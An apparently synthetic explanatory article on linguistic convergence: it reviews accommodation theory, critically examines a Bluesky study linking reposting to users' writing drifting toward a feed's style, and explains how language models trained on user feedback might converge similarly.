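# Reposting, linguistic convergence and AI models trained on user-amplified outputs

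## What linguistic convergence is and how a model learns from feedback

Linguistic convergence is a measurable shift in one writer's language toward that of another writer, a group or a feed (the stream of posts a social media platform shows a reader). It can appear in vocabulary, tone, sentence length or the use of small words such as *the* and *of*. Psychologists have studied it in conversation for about fifty years, and researchers now also look for it online. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) followed Bluesky users and found that those who reposted more of a feed's content later wrote more like that feed. A related question arises for chatbots, because companies train language models partly on users' reactions to their outputs.

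### Accommodation theory

The best-known account of convergence between people is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the early 1970s. It starts from the idea that people adjust how they talk according to how close they want to be to the person they are talking to. They may converge, diverge by playing up the differences, or keep their own style whatever the other person does, which is called maintenance.

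Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, give an example of convergence from the 1973 Watergate hearings, where John Dean, counsel to President Nixon, matched the formality of his language to that of four of the senators questioning him. Convergence can also happen between people who cannot see or hear each other. In an e-mail study that Giles and Ogay cite, women and men shifted toward the more typically male or female style of the people they were writing to.

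According to this theory, an important motive for converging is approval. People tend to like those who resemble them, so speakers who sound like their listeners can expect to be better liked. Converging also makes understanding easier. But it has a drawback, since a student who starts to talk like the professor may impress the professor and seem disloyal to the other students.

The same process can also work in reverse, making speakers diverge. Giles, Coupland and Coupland recount an example from 1970s Wales in *Communication, context, and consequence* (1991). Adults learning Welsh sat in language laboratory booths and answered survey questions from a very English-sounding speaker, who at one point asked why they were bothering with a "dying language with a dismal future". Their Welsh accents became broader than when they had answered an earlier, neutral question. Some used Welsh words in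 their replies, and one woman said nothing for a while and then conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

Convergence also comes in degrees. If one person speaks at 50 words a minute and the other at 100, the slower speaker can speed up to 75 or to 100, and both count as convergence. People converge toward how they *believe* the other person speaks. In experiments that Giles and colleagues describe, pairs of speakers of unequal status started out sounding alike. The lower-status speaker then sped up and took on a more standard accent, while the higher-status speaker slowed down and took on a less standard one, so they ended up further apart even though each was trying to match the other. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, also describe social media users as converging on the norms they perceive, for instance when Reddit users censor their own political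 talk because moderators are around.

Most of this research is about people who address each other. A feed has many authors, and most of them will never read what a given follower writes, so the wish to please a conversation partner cannot be assumed to explain convergence in feeds without further evidence.

### Four ways to end up alike

A newcomer joins a hypothetical forum where 70 percent of the posts are entirely in lower case. Three months later, the newcomer is writing in lower case too. There are at least four explanations for this change, and they have different consequences.

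A newcomer who writes in lower case may be imitating others, which means producing something because one has met an example of it. If about 70 percent of existing posts are in lower case, a newcomer who copied the form of a randomly chosen post each time would write in lower case about 70 percent of the time. A rate of 90 percent would suggest conformity, which means adopting what the majority does more readily than its share of the examples alone would explain.

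Learning from approval depends on how others respond to a post. If the newcomer tries both forms and only the lower-case posts get likes, the newcomer writes more posts in lower case. This could happen even in a forum where most people used capitals, as long as the likes went to the minority who did not.

A group can also grow alike through sorting, in which similar people join and stay, without anyone changing how they write. The newcomer may have already written in lower case and joined because the place felt familiar, while people who like capital letters gradually left.

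Real data rarely show which of these was at work. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) examined altered spellings of hashtags, which can arise in response to a content ban. Posts with more heavily altered spellings received more likes, and newcomers who took up such spellings tended to stay active longer. This pattern fits learning from approval, but it fits sorting just as well, since the people who adopted the spellings may have been the most committed from the start. The study also found that newcomers drove the practice forward, although one would expect them to be catching up with it.

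The timing of replies can help separate accommodation from existing similarity. In *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011) studied 215,000 conversations between 2,200 pairs of Twitter users who regularly talked to each other. For each pair, they measured how often one user's replies contained, say, a tentative word such as *maybe*, and how often replies to tweets containing such a word did. Accommodation is the second rate minus the first. In an invented example, a user who hedges in 20 percent of all replies to a friend but in 26 percent of replies to the friend's hedged tweets scores 0.06. Two friends who both hedge a lot because they are similar don't score higher for it, because their similarity affects both rates. The researchers found accommodation in 13 of the 14 categories of style word they focused on, all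 except *you* and related words. So sorting by similarity can't fully explain the matching in conversation, though the method can't distinguish imitation from a wish for approval.

### What users do on a platform

Pal and colleagues count six kinds of engagement with a feed. These kinds differ in whether the user writes anything and whether the act is amplification, meaning any user action that makes a text more visible or marks it as good.

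| Act | What the user does | New text? | Amplification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Publishes something original | Yes | No |
| Comment | Replies under someone's post | Yes | No |
| Quote | Shares a post with remarks added | Yes | Yes, even if the remarks are hostile |
| Repost | Shares a post unchanged | No | Yes |
| Like | Marks a post as good | No | Yes |
| Bookmark | Saves a feed to return to | No | No, it applies to a feed and not to a text |

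A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer belongs with the like. The user approves of a text and writes nothing.

As the table also shows, a link between reposting and convergence is interesting because a repost is an exact copy of somebody else's words. It is not direct evidence of how the reposter writes, so any convergence has to appear in the posts that the reposter writes separately.

### Measuring convergence

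To measure style apart from subject matter, researchers usually count function words, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. A person writing about football and a person writing about tax law can use *the* at the same rate. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues cite estimates that function words make up 0.05 percent of the English vocabulary but 55 percent of the words people use.

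The simplest comparison takes one rate from each of two texts. If *a* and *b* are the rates, the similarity is 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), which is 1 when the rates are equal. If one text has 6 articles per hundred words and the other has 10, the similarity is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75.

To compare a user with a whole feed, researchers usually use the feed's centroid, which is the average of its posts after each post is turned into a list of numbers. Those numbers can be function-word rates or an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network computes from a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe an embedding as a point in a space where closeness stands for similarity of meaning. Pal and colleagues use both kinds of centroid.

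The comparison itself is normally cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers seen as arrows from the origin:

cos(*u*, *c*) = (*u* · *c*) / (|*u*| |*c*|)

Here *u* · *c* means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, and |*u*| is the length of the arrow. Take just two numbers per text, articles and prepositions per hundred words, then personal pronouns per hundred words. Suppose a feed has three posts at (18, 4), (20, 5) and (22, 6). Its centroid is (20, 5). A chatty user starts at (12, 12), and the similarity is

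(12 × 20 + 12 × 5) / (16.97 × 20.62) = 300 / 349.9 ≈ 0.86.

Some months later the user is at (16, 8), and the same calculation gives 360 / 368.8 ≈ 0.98, so by this measure the user has converged on the feed. This does not mean the feed caused the change, since everyone on the platform may have moved the same way, so studies need a comparison group.

The measure considers only the arrow's direction, so a user at (10, 2.5) would score a perfect 1 despite using both kinds of word half as often as the feed does. Embeddings mix topic with style, so someone who merely takes up the feed's subjects will move closer to its embedding centroid. Different measures of style are also not interchangeable. In *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities*, Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied 2.3 million Reddit conversations and found that people matched each other in both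 function words and formality, but the two kinds of matching were almost completely uncorrelated. Function-word matching was stronger in quick replies and formality matching in slow ones, which suggests that matching function words is mostly automatic and matching formality is more deliberate.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, a program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If *all* comes first and *the* then has probability 0.77, the pair has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Continuing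 to multiply gives the probability of any complete answer. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt.

The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training changes the weights through gradient steps. Each step calculates the direction in which each weight should change to make a chosen text more probable, then shifts all the weights slightly that way. The probability of *all* might rise from 0.44 to 0.45, and the probabilities of other words would fall slightly because the total must stay at one. Because the same weights are used for every prompt, steps taken on lower-case posts about cooking can also make lower case more likely in answers about cars.

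A model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it the same way on a smaller, selected set of examples, which raises the probability the model assigns to them. If the examples are a forum's most-liked posts and 80 percent of them are in lower case, training moves the share of the model's posts written in lower case toward 80 percent.

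In their lecture slides *Post-training* (2026), Mueller and Gao describe reinforcement learning as learning through experience. With no example texts to copy, the model generates several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and gradient steps raise the probability of those that scored well. An answer the model never generates therefore cannot be rewarded.

The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that predicts how users or raters would judge an output. Companies use one because they could not have people rate every answer that training generates. A reward model typically learns from prompts with two answers each, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected, though it can also learn from thumbs-up clicks. If people have tended to prefer lower-case answers, the reward model will probably give high scores to lower-case answers that no one has seen.

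Unchecked, this process can move a model far from its starting point. Developers therefore often add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the trained model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 10* (2026) of a course on the later stages of training, Lambert summarizes the goal as the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability under the trained model times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its probability under the reference model.

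In the lower-case example, if the reference model writes half its answers in lower case, the penalty is about 0.08 for going to 70 percent and about 0.37 for going to 90 percent. If a lower-case answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, and reward and penalty count equally, the average reward minus the penalty is 0.62 at 70 percent but only 0.53 at 90 percent. The best point is near 73 percent, and it moves toward 100 percent as the penalty is weakened.

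Convergence through training changes a model's weights and carries over to every later user, unlike adaptation within a single conversation. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) examined this adaptation by having sixteen models continue dialogues that people had written and comparing the results with the original human replies. The models strongly adopted the conversation's style, and in many cases matched the length and vocabulary of the previous turn more closely than the human had. Their weights did not change, so the next conversation would start from the same place.

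The amplified style consists of the features of wording, tone and format that are more common among amplified texts than among all texts. On Bluesky, the person who reposts is also the person whose writing may change, but with a chatbot, users amplify text that the model generates. Does a model trained on amplified outputs still converge on the amplified style, as people on a feed do?

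## What the Bluesky study found about reposting

Pal and colleagues started from cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and others developed in the 1970s to explain the long-term influence of television. The theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, through years of viewing rather than any single programme. This effect takes two forms. Mainstreaming draws heavy viewers from different backgrounds toward a common outlook, and resonance strengthens the effect on viewers whose own lives resemble what they see on screen. Cultivation theory was about beliefs, and Pal and colleagues asked whether feeds also affect how people write.

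Bluesky suited the question because its users choose their feeds. The platform works much like Twitter, with posts of up to 300 characters, but anyone can write a program that selects posts and offer the result to others as a feed. Failla and Rossetti (2024), in *I’m in the Bluesky Tonight*, had already published a dataset of 235 million posts from about 4 million accounts, 81 percent of all accounts at the time. It runs from February 2023 to March 2024 and includes the output of 11 feeds, of which Pal and colleagues used three:

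- News carries headlines from verified news organisations. The dataset has 42,112 of its posts, from only 75 accounts.
- Blacksky carries the posts of Black users who have asked its administrator to add them. Everything they post then appears in the feed, whatever it is about. The dataset has 86,490 posts from 1,564 accounts.
- Science carries posts by scientists and science communicators, 33,831 of them from 1,716 accounts.

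The researchers expected mainstreaming from News and Science and resonance from Blacksky.

### Exposed users and their controls

The dataset doesn't record what users viewed, so Pal and colleagues treated a user's first engagement with a feed as the start of exposure. Any of the six kinds of engagement counted. The researchers divided the user's posts into those made before and after that date, and required the period before it to be at least 30 days long.

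Control users had never engaged with the feed being studied, though they might have engaged with others. They had no date of first engagement, so each got a placebo date drawn at random from the exposed users' dates. Suppose an exposed user first reposts a News headline on 10 November, and a control user gets the same date. If everybody on Bluesky wrote more gloomily from November on, both users' writing would shift, and comparing them would cancel out the shift.

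To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated each user's propensity score, the probability of engaging with the feed given the user's earlier behavior. They used about 520 features, including how often the user posted, how long the user had been on Bluesky, common phrases, and the rates of the word categories in LIWC, a word-counting program. They then sorted users into 15 bands by score and compared exposed and control users within each band. After matching, the largest remaining difference on any feature was 0.13 standard deviations for News, 0.12 for Science and 0.21 for Blacksky. Six features for Blacksky exceeded the researchers' limit of 0.15.

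The control group's placebo dates don't match the other group's dates as closely as they should. Pal and colleagues found that the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative date curves was 0.12 for News, 0.05 for Blacksky and 0.19 for Science. A gap of 0.19 means that on some day, the share of users who had entered their "after" period differed by 19 percentage points between the groups. Pal and colleagues call these gaps statistically insignificant, but with more than 50,000 users in each group, even a gap of 0.01 would be significant. Activity on Bluesky roughly doubled when it dropped its invitation requirement on 6 February 2024, so differences in timing may have affected the results, and the controls can't have fully removed that effect.

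### How the exposed users' writing differed

Pal and colleagues measured style by how often users wrote pronouns, other function words and words about time. They calculated the cosine similarity between each user's rates and the feed's average rates. They measured similarity in meaning the same way, using embeddings instead of word rates. The table gives the differences between exposed and control users as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among users.

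| Feed | Exposed users | Control users | Style (*d*) | Meaning (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 66,113 | 74,850 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Blacksky | 94,886 | 100,364 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Science | 56,355 | 58,943 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

All six differences are positive, which means the exposed users were closer to the feed. They are small to medium by the usual conventions. If both groups followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 would put the average exposed user above about 67 percent of the controls, and a *d* of 0.19 above about 58 percent.

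Blacksky has the largest effect on style and the smallest on meaning. The effect on meaning may be smaller because the feed shows its members' posts whatever their subject. Failla and Rossetti list *love*, *today* and *work* among its most frequent words, compared with *ukraine*, *russian* and *president* for News. The average of posts about everything is probably already close to what most people post, so users have less room to converge.

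Some of the detailed changes were similar in all three feeds. Exposed users used internet slang 32 to 47 percent less, *I* 5 to 25 percent less, and *they* 38 to 67 percent more. Pal and colleagues call this formalization and interpret it as mainstreaming. But an index that runs from personal, narrative writing to analytical writing moved very slightly toward the personal end in every feed (*d* between -0.02 and -0.04), which doesn't fit well with formalization. The researchers cite Blacksky as evidence of resonance, since words such as *should* and *would* rose by 20 percent there. Those words did not change significantly in the other two feeds.

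The percentages need some caution because some are impossible under the paper's definition, which compares the exposed group's average after exposure with the control group's. Exposed users' words would be 68 to 93 percent longer than the controls', far too large a difference for ordinary English. The use of one group of literary words would have fallen by 1,968 percent, but it can't fall by more than 100 percent. The figures would make sense if the researchers had instead compared each group's change since the baseline period, which can be close to zero or negative, though the paper doesn't define them that way. If the researchers did compare changes, the values of *d* may also describe how far users moved rather than where they ended up, which would be better evidence of convergence.

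*The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, adds to the doubt about some of the measures. It examined the psychological wellbeing of News users with the same dataset and a similar matching procedure. In this study, exposed users' words were slightly *shorter* than the controls', at 4.23 letters against 4.45. A readability index that was higher among exposed users in the language study was much lower among them in the wellbeing study. The results on word length and readability therefore deserve little weight. The wellbeing study didn't measure closeness to the feed, so it provides no check on the results on style and meaning.

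### Reposting and the five other acts

The finding about reposting comes from a separate analysis of exposed users only. For each feed, Pal and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from several others:

distance after = constant + *b* × distance before + β₁ log(posts) + β₂ log(comments) + … + β₆ log(bookmarks)

Distance here is the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between a user's writing and the feed centroid. A negative coefficient means that users who did more of an activity ended up closer to the feed than users who started equally far away and did the same amount of everything else.

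| Act | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | +0.010 | -0.041 | -0.027 |
| Comment | -0.009 | -0.017 | +0.010 |
| Quote | -0.005 | -0.008 | +0.009 |
| Repost | -0.012 | -0.010 | -0.017 |
| Like | -0.001 | -0.004 | -0.005 |
| Bookmark | -0.028 | +0.027 (not significant) | -0.077 |
| *R*² | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The coefficient for reposting is negative in all three feeds and varies little, from -0.010 to -0.017. Pal and colleagues give the range in their text as -0.012 to -0.017, which leaves out the Blacksky figure in their table. The coefficients for posting, commenting, quoting and bookmarking each change sign between feeds. The coefficient for likes is also negative in all three, but tiny. The researchers are therefore right to call reposting the most consistent predictor of convergence.

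In Blacksky, the coefficient for posting is four times as large as the one for reposting, and in Science the coefficients for posting and bookmarking are both larger than the one for reposting. People who write more posts of their own are closer in language to Blacksky and Science but further from News. Pal and colleagues suggest that people who write within a community adopt its style, whereas ordinary users who write their own posts drift away from the style of headlines.

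If the researchers took the natural logarithm of each count plus one, as is common, going from no reposts to 9 lowers the distance to the News feed by 0.012 × 2.3, or about 0.028. Going from 9 to 99 lowers it by the same amount. The chatty user in the first section's example moved about four times as far as either step, from a similarity of 0.86 to 0.98.

Even with logarithms, the six acts aren't directly comparable, because a user can repost hundreds of items but can bookmark a given feed only once. On the same assumption, bookmarking the Science feed lowers the distance by 0.077 × 0.69, or 0.053, while 99 reposts lower it by 0.017 × 4.6, or 0.078. So which act looks stronger depends on the number of reposts.

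The *t*-statistics in the paper avoid this problem because they divide each coefficient by its uncertainty and don't depend on the unit of counting. Ranked by the size of the *t*-statistic, posting comes first in every feed, although in News it is associated with divergence from the feed and is only narrowly ahead of reposting (34.7 against 32.9). Reposting comes second in News and Science and third in Blacksky. Bookmarking, which Pal and colleagues describe as the largest single effect in Science, ranks fifth there.

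They also take the high values of *R*², the share of the differences between users that the equation accounts for, as confirmation that engagement explains alignment beyond where users started. But the equation includes where users started, and people who wrote like the feed in January will mostly still do so in March. The paper gives no *R*² for an equation without the six acts, so readers can't tell how much the acts add in total. Leaving out a single act lowers *R*² by *t*²(1 − *R*²) divided by roughly the number of users. If the regressions covered all matched exposed users, leaving out reposts would lower *R*² by about 0.005 in News, 0.002 in Blacksky and 0.014 in Science. With samples this large, an effect can be very certain and still account for only about one percent of the differences between people, or less.

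Pal and colleagues suggest that reposting may indicate repeated exposure and endorsement. Someone who has reposted 50 items from a feed has probably read hundreds, and since the dataset doesn't record reading, the number of reposts may partly stand in for it. That would fit cultivation theory, in which the amount of exposure is what matters, but the act of reposting then needn't have any effect by itself. This explanation is more convincing than their other suggestion, that reposting is the most passive form of amplification, in contrast to writing original posts. Liking a post takes even less effort and is less visible to other people, so if passivity were what mattered, likes should predict convergence at least as well as reposts do. The coefficients for likes are between about a tenth and a third of those for reposts.

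### What counted as exposure

A "bookmark" in the study is a public like of the feed. Quelle and Bovet (2024) explain in *Bluesky* that bookmarks are private on the platform, while anyone can see likes of a feed. Failla and Rossetti used *bookmark* in the preprint of their dataset paper and changed it to *like* in the published version. Someone who saved a feed and read it every day without liking it would not appear in these counts.

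These likes are also rare. The dataset has 1,314 for News, 2,590 for Blacksky and 4,506 for Science, so at most 2, 3 and 8 percent of the exposed users could have given one. Nearly everyone else qualified through contact with posts that appeared in the feed, which they could have come across elsewhere. For example, a person who follows a newspaper's account and reposts a headline counts as exposed to the News feed even if they have never opened it.

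This weakens the claim that Bluesky's opt-in feeds cleanly separate exposed users from unexposed ones. It weakens the finding about reposting less, and a slightly different version still holds. People who repost more from the accounts in a feed end up writing more like those accounts, however the posts reached them.

### Whose words went into the averages

Another question is whether the researchers counted reposted text as the reposter's own writing. If they did, reposting would automatically bring users closer to the feed. The chatty user in the first section's example started at (12, 12), and the feed's centroid was at (20, 5). If half the texts attributed to this user were typical reposts from the feed, the user's average would be (16, 8.5) and the similarity would rise from 0.86 to 0.97, even though the user's own writing had not changed.

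Of the 235 million "posts" in the dataset, 63 million are reposts. Bluesky's data did not mark reposts, so Failla and Rossetti inferred them. When they found a post by user B while collecting user A's timeline, they labelled it as a repost and kept its text. Anyone who averages all the entries under A's name without filtering out the reposts will mistakenly include B's words.

Pal and colleagues probably filtered out reposts. They write that they averaged "authored posts" for the measure of meaning, and their wellbeing study lists posts and reposts separately. They don't specify what they did for the measure of style, or which of the two measures the regression uses. The coefficients are inconclusive. If reposts had been included, a user's own posts would dilute them and increase the distance to the feed. The News results fit that pattern, but in Blacksky and Science, own posts go with a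 smaller distance. Anyone with the public dataset could check by removing the labelled reposts and running the regression again.

The feed centroid may contain posts by the users under study, since posting in a feed counts as engagement and everything a Blacksky member writes goes into the feed. This probably matters little, because the 1,564 Blacksky authors are at most 1.6 percent of the exposed users, and the average author supplied about 55 of the centroid's 86,490 posts, or less than 0.1 percent. For Science, authors are at most 3 percent of the exposed users. Any distortion should mostly affect the coefficient for posting.

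### Why people who post more look more typical

A more serious problem comes from averaging. Take a user whose habitual style matches the feed's exactly, and represent it by an arrow of length 1 pointing at the centroid. Individual posts vary with mood and subject, so each one differs from the habit by a random arrow of length 3. With hundreds of dimensions, a random arrow is almost always nearly at right angles to any given direction. Averaging *n* posts shrinks the random part to 3/√*n*, and the similarity to the centroid is then about

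1 / √(1 + 9/*n*)

That gives 0.32 for one post, 0.71 for nine and 0.95 for ninety. The user's style is the same in all three cases, but averaging more posts gives a better estimate of it.

Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, show that this bias affects most common measures of distance, including cosine similarity. For squared distance, the expected result is the true squared distance plus the variances of all the estimated entries, so uncertainty always increases the expected result. When they divided Twitter users into groups at random, so that the true distance had to be zero, they still found distances above zero, which were larger when the samples were small or the groups unequal in size. They correct the bias by estimating the variances and subtracting them. In the example above, the squared distance between the user's average and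 the true habit is about 9, 1 and 0.1 for one, nine and ninety posts, and after the correction it would be zero on average in each case. Pal and colleagues don't report such a correction. *All Who Wander* (2015), an earlier study of people who take part in many online communities, includes a warning about a related problem, that apparent differences in language matching can be a side effect of some users posting in communities that produce more text.

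The bias probably favours convergence in the comparison between exposed and control users. In the wellbeing study, exposed News users wrote 1.15 posts and 2.04 comments a day after exposure, compared with 0.38 and 0.28 for their matched controls. That is about 96 texts against 20 over 30 days. With the same signal and noise as above, the similarities would be 0.96 and 0.83 even if both users wrote in exactly the same way. A few very active people raise these averages, so the gap between typical users is smaller. Matching doesn't remove the bias, because it equalizes how often people posted only before exposure.

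Pal and colleagues also measured how much of a user's text consists of words the user has already used. This share rises automatically as the text gets longer, because common words such as *the* recur. The exposed users repeated more in every feed, with a *d* of 0.61 in Science, 0.45 in News and 0.13 in Blacksky. The effects on meaning come in the same order, as one would expect if repetition and meaning both partly reflected the amount of text. The effects on style don't follow that order.

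The finding about reposting is less likely to be a product of noise, because the regression compares people who wrote the same number of posts. Heavy reposters therefore can't look closer to the feed merely because they also post a lot. In News, people who post more are *further* from the centroid, the opposite of what noise alone would produce.

That reply is good but incomplete. In the example, going from one post to nine raises the similarity by 0.39, while the larger proportional step from nine to ninety raises it by only 0.25. A logarithm can't fit this curve because it assigns the same increase to equal proportional steps, and part of the resulting error could appear as an effect of reposting. The regression also counts only comments on posts in the feed. If the average includes a user's other comments, and heavy reposters write more of those, the number of reposts would partly reflect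 the uncounted text. The reposting effect is only about 0.03 for the first nine reposts, so even a modest error could matter. Comparing users on an equal number of randomly chosen posts would remove most of the problem.

### How far the result reaches

Pal and colleagues list several limits of their study. They studied three feeds on one fairly new platform with an unusual user base, they analysed only English posts, and they didn't examine which kinds of content within a feed have the effect. Their data end in March 2024, so they can't tell whether the changes last, grow or reverse.

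The researchers required 30 days of earlier posts, so within the time limit, someone who joined when Bluesky opened to the public on 6 February 2024 could contribute at most 11 days of writing after exposure. The results therefore mostly concern people who had joined by invitation.

Earlier research gives conflicting evidence about what happens later. Next to their result on reposting, Pal and colleagues cite a study of beer-review forums, whose members wrote reviews and did not repost. According to the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics (2015)*, those members first aligned with the community's language, then stopped adapting at a point that depended on how long they would end up staying. A short study period might capture only the first phase. *All Who Wander*, by contrast, found that people active in many communities kept moving closer to each community's language when the measure included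 frequent content words, and that those about to leave matched it better than those who stayed.

The researchers also acknowledge that their design doesn't establish causality. Matching can only balance what they measured, so heavy reposters may already have resembled the feed in ways that the 520 features and the starting distance don't capture. Random assignment would avoid this problem, but the randomized evidence so far concerns other outcomes. In an eight-week Bluesky experiment described in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), an engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

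## Does reposting change how people write, or mark people who are already alike?

Suppose a Bluesky user named Maya reposts dozens of items from the Science feed over the winter, and by spring her own posts read more like that feed. She may have learned the style by reposting, since picking out a post and sharing it under her own name may have helped her remember its wording in a way that reading alone would not.

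Her reposts may instead be a sign of heavier exposure, as Pal and colleagues suggest, and the reading may be what changes her writing.

Reposts may also be a sign that people already agreed. Perhaps Maya began a doctorate in biology in the autumn. She shares science posts because the subject interests her, and she is learning to write like a scientist from her supervisor. Her writing would have changed in the same way even if she had never opened Bluesky.

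The group may also have grown more alike through sorting, without anyone's writing changing. Pal and colleagues rule out the simplest version of this by accounting for how close each user's writing was to the feed at the start. But people who stopped posting left no later writing to compare. If the heavy reposters who stopped were mostly those who didn't fit in, the writing of those who remained would be closer to the feed than that of heavy reposters in general.

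These explanations predict different results for two hypothetical experiments: removing the repost button while people keep reading the same posts, and hiding the posts in the feed.

| Explanation | Does a person's own writing change? | Without the repost button | Without the feed's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting teaches the style | Yes, because of reposting | Convergence weakens | Convergence stops |
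| Reposting marks heavier exposure | Yes, because of reading | Convergence continues | Convergence stops |
| Reposting marks prior agreement | Yes, for reasons outside the feed | Convergence continues | Convergence continues |
| The group sorts | No | The group still grows alike | Depends on whether people stay for the posts |

Researchers have run versions of both experiments, but they did not measure how close people's writing came to a feed's style. Most of the evidence on style comes from observing people without intervening.

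### Influence and similarity

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) opens with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian jumps after his friend Joey, Joey's example may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because both like roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills may lead both to jump off bridges. Or the bridge may be collapsing under them both. Holding Joey back protects Ian only if Joey's example has an effect.

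Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone generally can't separate influence from similarity when the similarity is hidden. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends, and friends tend to share a taste for thrills. Joey's past behavior is then evidence of Ian's taste as well as his own, and Ian's taste affects what he does next. Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's future behavior even if Ian never saw what Joey did. Controlling for Ian's own past behavior doesn't solve the problem.

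The same thing can happen with reposting. In a hypothetical example, 200 users start at the same distance from the Science feed. Half of them have just begun a doctorate, but the data don't show this. Of the 100 doctoral students, 80 repost heavily, compared with 20 of the 100 others. Over the next few months, every doctoral student moves 0.10 closer to the feed and nobody else moves, regardless of how much they repost. The average heavy reposter has moved 0.08 closer and the average light reposter 0.02. Reposting appears to bring people 0.06 closer, even though it has no effect in this example. Adjusting for the starting distance, as Pal and colleagues did, makes no difference here because everyone started at the same distance.

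A researcher who knew which users were doctoral students and compared heavy with light reposters within each group would correctly find no effect. More generally, Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can measure influence if the data capture either the part of the hidden trait that leads people to connect or the part that affects their behavior. Researchers have to judge whether the data do so from knowledge of the subject, because no statistical test can settle it.

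If reposters' writing moved toward that of a feed's authors while the authors' writing stayed the same, that would not be enough to show that the authors influenced them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people befriended others with a similar hidden trait and nobody influenced anybody. A friend's past behavior still predicted a person's later behavior, and when only one of the two counted the other as a friend, the prediction was stronger in one direction. Influence can also be mistaken for existing similarity. In another of their simulations, people copied their neighbors' choices, and a trait that had no effect on those choices came to predict them.

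Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, estimated how much of an apparent contagion was due to similarity between friends. They followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months after Yahoo launched a mobile app in July 2007. By the end, the percentage of contacts who had adopted the app was five times as high for adopters as for non-adopters. Friends also tended to adopt within two days of each other, which looks like one persuading the other.

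The researchers then matched users who had adopter friends with users who had none but were equally likely to have them, based on 46 characteristics such as location, phone use and the kinds of pages they viewed. In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one adopter friend adopted at nine times the rate of randomly chosen users without one, but only about three times the rate of matched users. Across the whole period, influence accounted for at most 49.8 percent of adoptions among people with an adopter friend, and similarity accounted for the rest.

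The 49.8 percent is an upper limit because matching accounts only for recorded characteristics. As Shalizi and Thomas point out, some of it may still reflect similarity in something that Yahoo's data didn't include. The figure also concerns an app, so it can't be applied directly to writing style. The Bluesky finding about reposting is less well controlled than the Yahoo estimate. Pal and colleagues matched exposed users with controls on 520 features, but they adjusted their comparison of heavy and light reposters only for starting distance and the amount of other activity.

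Many findings on language fit both explanations. *Lexical convergence and collective identities on Facebook* (Brugnoli, Cinelli and colleagues, 2019) analysed about a million comments on 73 Italian pages about science or conspiracy theories. The more two people commented on the same posts, the more alike their vocabularies were. They may have picked up each other's words, or people with similar vocabularies may be drawn to the same posts. Pairs who commented on more of the same posts have also written more, which by itself tends to raise cosine similarity, the measure the researchers used.

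### Experiments that changed the feed

Random assignment keeps what people see from depending on their hidden traits. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' feeds to test whether this changed what those users wrote. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 users.

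In one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being omitted whenever the user loaded the feed. In another group, posts containing negative words were omitted in the same way. Each group had its own controls, whose feeds omitted a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own status updates.

People who saw fewer positive posts cut their share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, which is one word in a thousand, or one word in about 25 posts of average length. Their share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. People who saw fewer negative posts used a smaller share of negative words, by 0.07 points, and a larger share of positive words, by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's *d* of 0.02.

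What people read on a feed affects their word choice, and hidden similarity can't explain this. But the effect is tiny, less than a tenth the size of the style differences between exposed and control users on Bluesky. Months of contact may have more effect than one week with some posts missing, and emotional words may respond differently from function words. Much of the Bluesky difference may also have a cause other than influence.

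The experiment doesn't show that users copied anybody's wording either. As Kramer and colleagues note, mimicry can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. A change of mood could, and it would affect people's vocabulary without anyone learning a style.

The study also raised ethical concerns. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out, but he did not question the results.

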